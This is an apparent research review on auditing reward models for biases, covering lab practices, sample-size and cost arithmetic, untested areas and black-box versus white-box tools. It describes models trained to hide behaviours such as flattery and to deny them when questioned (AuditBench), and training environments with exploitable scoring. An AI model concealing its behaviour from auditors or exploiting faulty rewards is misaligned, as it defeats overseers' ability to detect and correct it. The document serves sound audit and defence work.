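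The closest public evidence of routine checks is an August 2026 post from Anthropic, which describes an automated review of all training environments before and during training runs. In April, the company stopped all changes to those environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as exploitable scoring, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. The review covers tasks and their scoring in general, but the post does not report paired tests of a reward model trained on human preferences.

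OpenAI's goblin audit examined a reward signal directly, but it began with reports from users and staff after release. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but gives no schedule for using them. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI argue that understanding reward models "should be a core part of the research workflow", which is a recommendation rather than a description of current practice. OpenAI's August 2026 post says the company is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, but includes no test results.

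Outside assessors may eventually report more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's models from within. Its summary lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, but not reward models. In the posts discussed here, neither company says how strong the biases are in any reward model it uses in production, or what limits would make it refuse to train on one.

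## How many queries to spend and what stays untested

A release rule that holds back any attribute whose confidence interval is too wide will hold back many attributes if the tests are small. A tester can avoid most of these holds by calculating in advance how many pairs each test needs.

### How many pairs one attribute needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing two versions of the same response. If repeated queries always return the same score, the formula reduces to

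n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / d²

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the effect size, which is the bias strength divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The z terms are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power). The numerator is then 2.80², or 7.84, so a tester needs 196 pairs to detect d = 0.2 and 784 pairs to detect d = 0.1.

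To use the formula, a tester has to know the standard deviation of the differences. Wang and colleagues' confidence intervals for triple spaces imply standard deviations between 1.7 and 3.5 points, depending on the topic. For their reward model, d = 0.2 therefore means a bias strength between 0.35 and 0.7. Detecting a bias of 0.35, the limit in the illustrative release rule, would take about 190 pairs on the least variable topics and 800 on the most variable one. A pilot with 30 pairs gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

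Tests that use the judge's verdicts need a similar number of pairs. One verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it takes 196 pairs to distinguish a win rate of 40% from 50%, and 784 to distinguish 45% from 50%. A tester who sees only the reward model's choices needs more pairs than one who sees its scores. If the score differences follow a bell curve, detecting d = 0.2 takes about 310 pairs from choices, compared with 196 from scores.

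These numbers assume independent prompts. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the usual standard error is too small. Miller found that the correct one was 3.05 times as large on one reading test and 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. Wang and colleagues' method of writing several prompts for each brainstormed situation also produces related groups. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, use a standard correction for repeated measurements:

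effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

When results within a group are correlated, n items give as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten prompts per situation and a correlation of 0.2, 200 prompts give about as much information as 71 independent prompts. It is better to write one prompt for each of 200 situations.

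Repeating each query reduces the noise in a generative reward model's verdicts, but adding new prompts usually helps more. In one of Miller's examples, answering each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Asking ten times as many questions once each would take the same number of queries and lower it to about 4.2. Miller also advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A tester should use the same temperature that training will use.

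### What it costs to test many attributes

If a tester runs 50 tests at the 5% level on a reward model with no biases, two or three will give false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each attribute is tested at the 0.1% level. This raises the first z term to 3.29, and detecting d = 0.2 then takes about 427 pairs per attribute. All 50 attributes take 21,350 pairs, compared with 9,800 without the correction.

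Keeping the sample small means missing smaller effects. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, used 100 pairs per comparison. With that many, it could detect an effect of at least 0.28 in a single test, but the minimum rose to between 0.43 and 0.50, depending on the family of tests, after correction for multiple testing. The study could therefore detect the effect of changing a respondent's education, which was 0.59. Changing the gender had an effect of 0.12, which would have taken about 1,700 pairs to detect.

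Testing in two stages takes fewer pairs. Suppose a tester first checks all 50 attributes on 100 pairs each and keeps those with a one-sided p-value below 0.20. A real bias of d = 0.2 has an 88% chance of passing this stage. If 15 attributes pass, testing each on 445 new pairs gives 90% power after correction for 15 tests. The two stages together have an overall power of 79%, close to that of the single-stage design, and take about 11,700 pairs, just over half as many. The saving is smaller if many attributes pass the first stage.

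### The price of a routine audit

A routine audit might test 50 attributes on 200 prompts each, for a total of 10,000 pairs. It needs 20,000 rewrites, because both sides of every pair are rewritten, plus 20,000 scores and 10,000 judge comparisons. With the Bonferroni correction, it can detect effects of about 0.29 or more.

The table gives the cost of this audit for prompts of 50 tokens and responses of 300 tokens. Instructions add 400 tokens for the rewriter and 350 for the judge, and the judge writes 200 tokens per verdict. API rates differ between suppliers and change often, so the prices are assumptions: $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written for the rewriter, $3 and $15 for the judge, and $0.10 per million read for the reward model.

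| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 20,000 | 15 million | 6 million | $19.50 |
| Scoring | 20,000 | 7 million | None | $0.70 |
| Judging | 10,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $60.00 |

Rewriting and judging make up 99% of the $80 total. The rewriting cost is realistic, since it would be $24 at the rate Reber and colleagues report, about $60 for 50,000 rewrites. Showing the judge each pair in both orders adds $60. Human labels would cost far more. Having three people label 20 pairs for each attribute would cost $3,000 at the $1 per judgment that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid.

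Judging was the main expense for Wang and colleagues too. If each prompt supplies one response, their settings imply up to 11,264 pairs per topic before the final tests, or about 225,000 for 20 topics. Judging these would cost between $1,000 and $1,600 at the assumed prices. Their search reduces the judging by first dropping the candidates with the lowest bias strength. A tester with a fixed list of attributes can do the same by sending the judge only those that the reward model favours, but this would miss any that it wrongly penalises.

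Other kinds of test have quite different costs:

| Test | Rewrites or sampled responses | Scores | Judge comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests of 50 attributes on 200 prompts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | $80 |
| Ten perturbations of 500 labelled pairs | 5,000 | 11,000 | 500 | $8 |
| One-word search with two questions | 0 | 256,000 | 0 | Under $1 |
| Best-of-N probe with 64 responses to each of 300 prompts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 600 | $16 |
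| Short training run | About 100,000 | About 100,000 | 600 | $390 |

The perturbation suite is cheap because simple code can make the five prompt-side changes and the pairs already have labels. The 500 judge comparisons are spot checks that the rewritten responses keep their ranking. The one-word search covers a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and would take seven hours at ten requests per second. It costs little if the supplier charges per token, but could be the most expensive test in the table if the supplier charges per request. The figures for the training run are based on 200 steps with 512 responses each, 192 processor-hours as in Bukharin and colleagues' work, and $2 per processor-hour.

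These figures exclude the tester's time. Reading 20 pairs for each of 50 attributes takes about 17 hours at one minute per pair.

### A small suite for every model and a large one for major changes

A team that trains many reward models can run a small suite on each and save the large one for major changes. The small suite might include:

- paired tests of ten attributes that have caused trouble before, and of five others drawn in turn from a longer list
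- the ten perturbations
- the best-of-N probe with the current starting policy

At the prices above, this costs about $50. The large suite would test all 50 attributes on 427 prompts with three rewriters, run the automated search, collect human labels and do a short training run. It would cost about $5,000, more than half of it for the human labels. For a team that trains 20 reward models a year, two of them after major changes, the combined plan costs about $11,000, compared with $100,000 for running the large suite every time.

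A change that looks minor could introduce a bias that isn't on the short list. If the longer list has 40 other attributes and the team tests five of them on each reward model, each attribute is tested only once every eight models, so a new fault could go unnoticed in seven models. The team also has to decide which changes count as major. A new base model, new preference data or a new language clearly counts. Any change to the mix of reward signals should count too, since the changes behind the GPT-4o rollback had each looked beneficial on their own.

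### What 3,000 prompts without a failure establish

Suppose a tester runs one test on each of 3,000 independent prompts and finds no failures, such as a false answer scoring higher than a true one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For n prompts with no failures, the limit is about 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%.

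An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows 1,000 failures in a million training samples. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. The limit holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.125%.

Optimisation can make rare failures much more common. If 0.1% of a policy's responses are bad ones that the reward model scores above everything else, about 6% of prompts will have at least one such response among 64 samples, and best-of-64 selection will choose it. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further by changing the policy, and the 0.1% limit applies only to the policy the tester sampled.

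The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample. Several areas usually remain untested:

- **Rare triggers.** If a phrase that causes a fault appears in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including it.
- **Long conversations.** Most of the published tests use one prompt and one response. A reward model might score flattery differently after 30 turns.
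- **Agent tasks.** Changing one early action in a record of an agent's work can make every later step inconsistent, so it is hard to build a counterfactual pair.
- **Other languages.** The rewriter and the judge may also be less reliable in a language the tester hasn't checked.

Testing every combination of topic, language and conversation length quickly becomes impractical. With 20 topics, 10 languages and 3 lengths, there are 600 combinations, and at 196 pairs each, testing a single attribute would take 117,600 pairs. A tester has to choose the combinations that training will use most and those where a fault would do the most harm.

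Wang and colleagues think their automated search missed some biases, though probably no obvious ones. Their synthetic prompts also may not resemble what users really ask.

Liu and Yang measured how often an audit finds known flaws, though they tested small models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, not reward models. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script written for these types of flaw found all 24. But the models had only 25 inputs, and the patient groups affected by planted flaws made up 6 to 13% of the training patients. A reward model accepts any text, and a flaw that affects one prompt in 10,000 would be much harder to find. Of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported that the researchers could check, 15% were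 not in the model, so a tester should confirm a language model's findings with new queries.

### What access to the weights would add

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a failure, but a finite number of them can't rule failures out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and they give little guidance on how to fix a fault. Access to the weights gives an auditor three further kinds of tool.

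Gradients make searches more efficient because they estimate the effect of many possible changes at once, while a search like REFORM has to score candidate tokens one at a time. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box attacks are slower ways of approximating a gradient search, but acknowledge that some work about as well against language models.

Probes test what information a model represents internally. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier to predict a label from the internal representation that the model uses to compute its score. They do this for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On a two-way test of harmlessness, the classifier scored 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B but only 54.5% for RM-Gemma-2B, which suggests that the smaller model represents little information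 about harm in a form that a simple classifier can use.

Probes for complexity scored exactly 90.9% on five of the reward models and within 0.2 points of that on four others. The classifiers may have been choosing the more common label, in which case the high scores are not evidence about the reward models. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the reward model's score depends on it. A reward model can represent verbosity accurately without favouring it, so testing for that preference still requires a paired test.

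Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that developers can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose activity differs strongly between preferred and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to identify those related to safety. In principle, such tools could find a bias that no tester had thought of. But when Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable features that raise the score, their first experiments were less fruitful than their black-box search, though they still consider the approach worth studying.

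Casper and colleagues give an example of the stronger evidence that white-box access might provide. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's internal representations, that is better evidence against the problem than any number of unbiased answers. The argument is sound, but a modern reward model seems unlikely to pass this test. It has to use the prompt to score the response, so it will probably represent the user's stated politics whether or not they affect the score.

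### Whether white-box tools find more in practice

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on language models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

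| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another model generating varied inputs for one of three black-box techniques | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit, and no white-box tool matched the best black-box ones. But the black-box gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The gains were smaller for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing.

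The result is a useful reply to Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that weights contain no extra information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from white-box access. The most successful black-box techniques also have the model continue text, which a scalar reward model can't do. Using another language model to generate many different inputs is the technique most likely to carry over to reward models.

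Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra describe what two neural networks compute, both with their weights and with queries alone. Its descriptions explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when it had the weights, and 94.7% when it could only query them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't test whether having the weights helps to find flaws.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by changing how strongly a language model represents a concept internally. It often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little, and a different black-box test then confirmed the bias. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box results depend heavily on the choice of inputs, but it also shows that better inputs could have revealed the bias.

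A reward model's weights seem most useful for deciding where to look for faults, because a tester can check from the scores alone whether a suspected fault would affect training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that limiting auditors to queries avoids some of the risks of fuller access. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface on the developer's servers, without receiving a copy of the weights.

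They also recommend giving auditors documents and training data. For a reward model, the labelling guidelines and a sample of preference pairs could be more useful than the weights. An auditor who sees which features the labellers tended to choose knows what to test first.

### How little the evidence covers laboratories' own reward models

Most of the published tests used reward models whose weights anyone can download. Many of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers tested a few of them repeatedly, especially the Skywork models. The test procedures should carry over more easily than the findings to the reward models used to train the leading chatbots. Those models may be larger, and OpenAI has said that it combines several reward signals. They may not have specific faults such as the preference for triple spaces, and they may have others that no open model shares.

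The public learns about laboratories' own reward models mainly from the laboratories themselves. OpenAI chose which results to publish from its goblin audit and its rubrics for populations A and B. To repeat either analysis, outside researchers would need at least query access to the same reward models.
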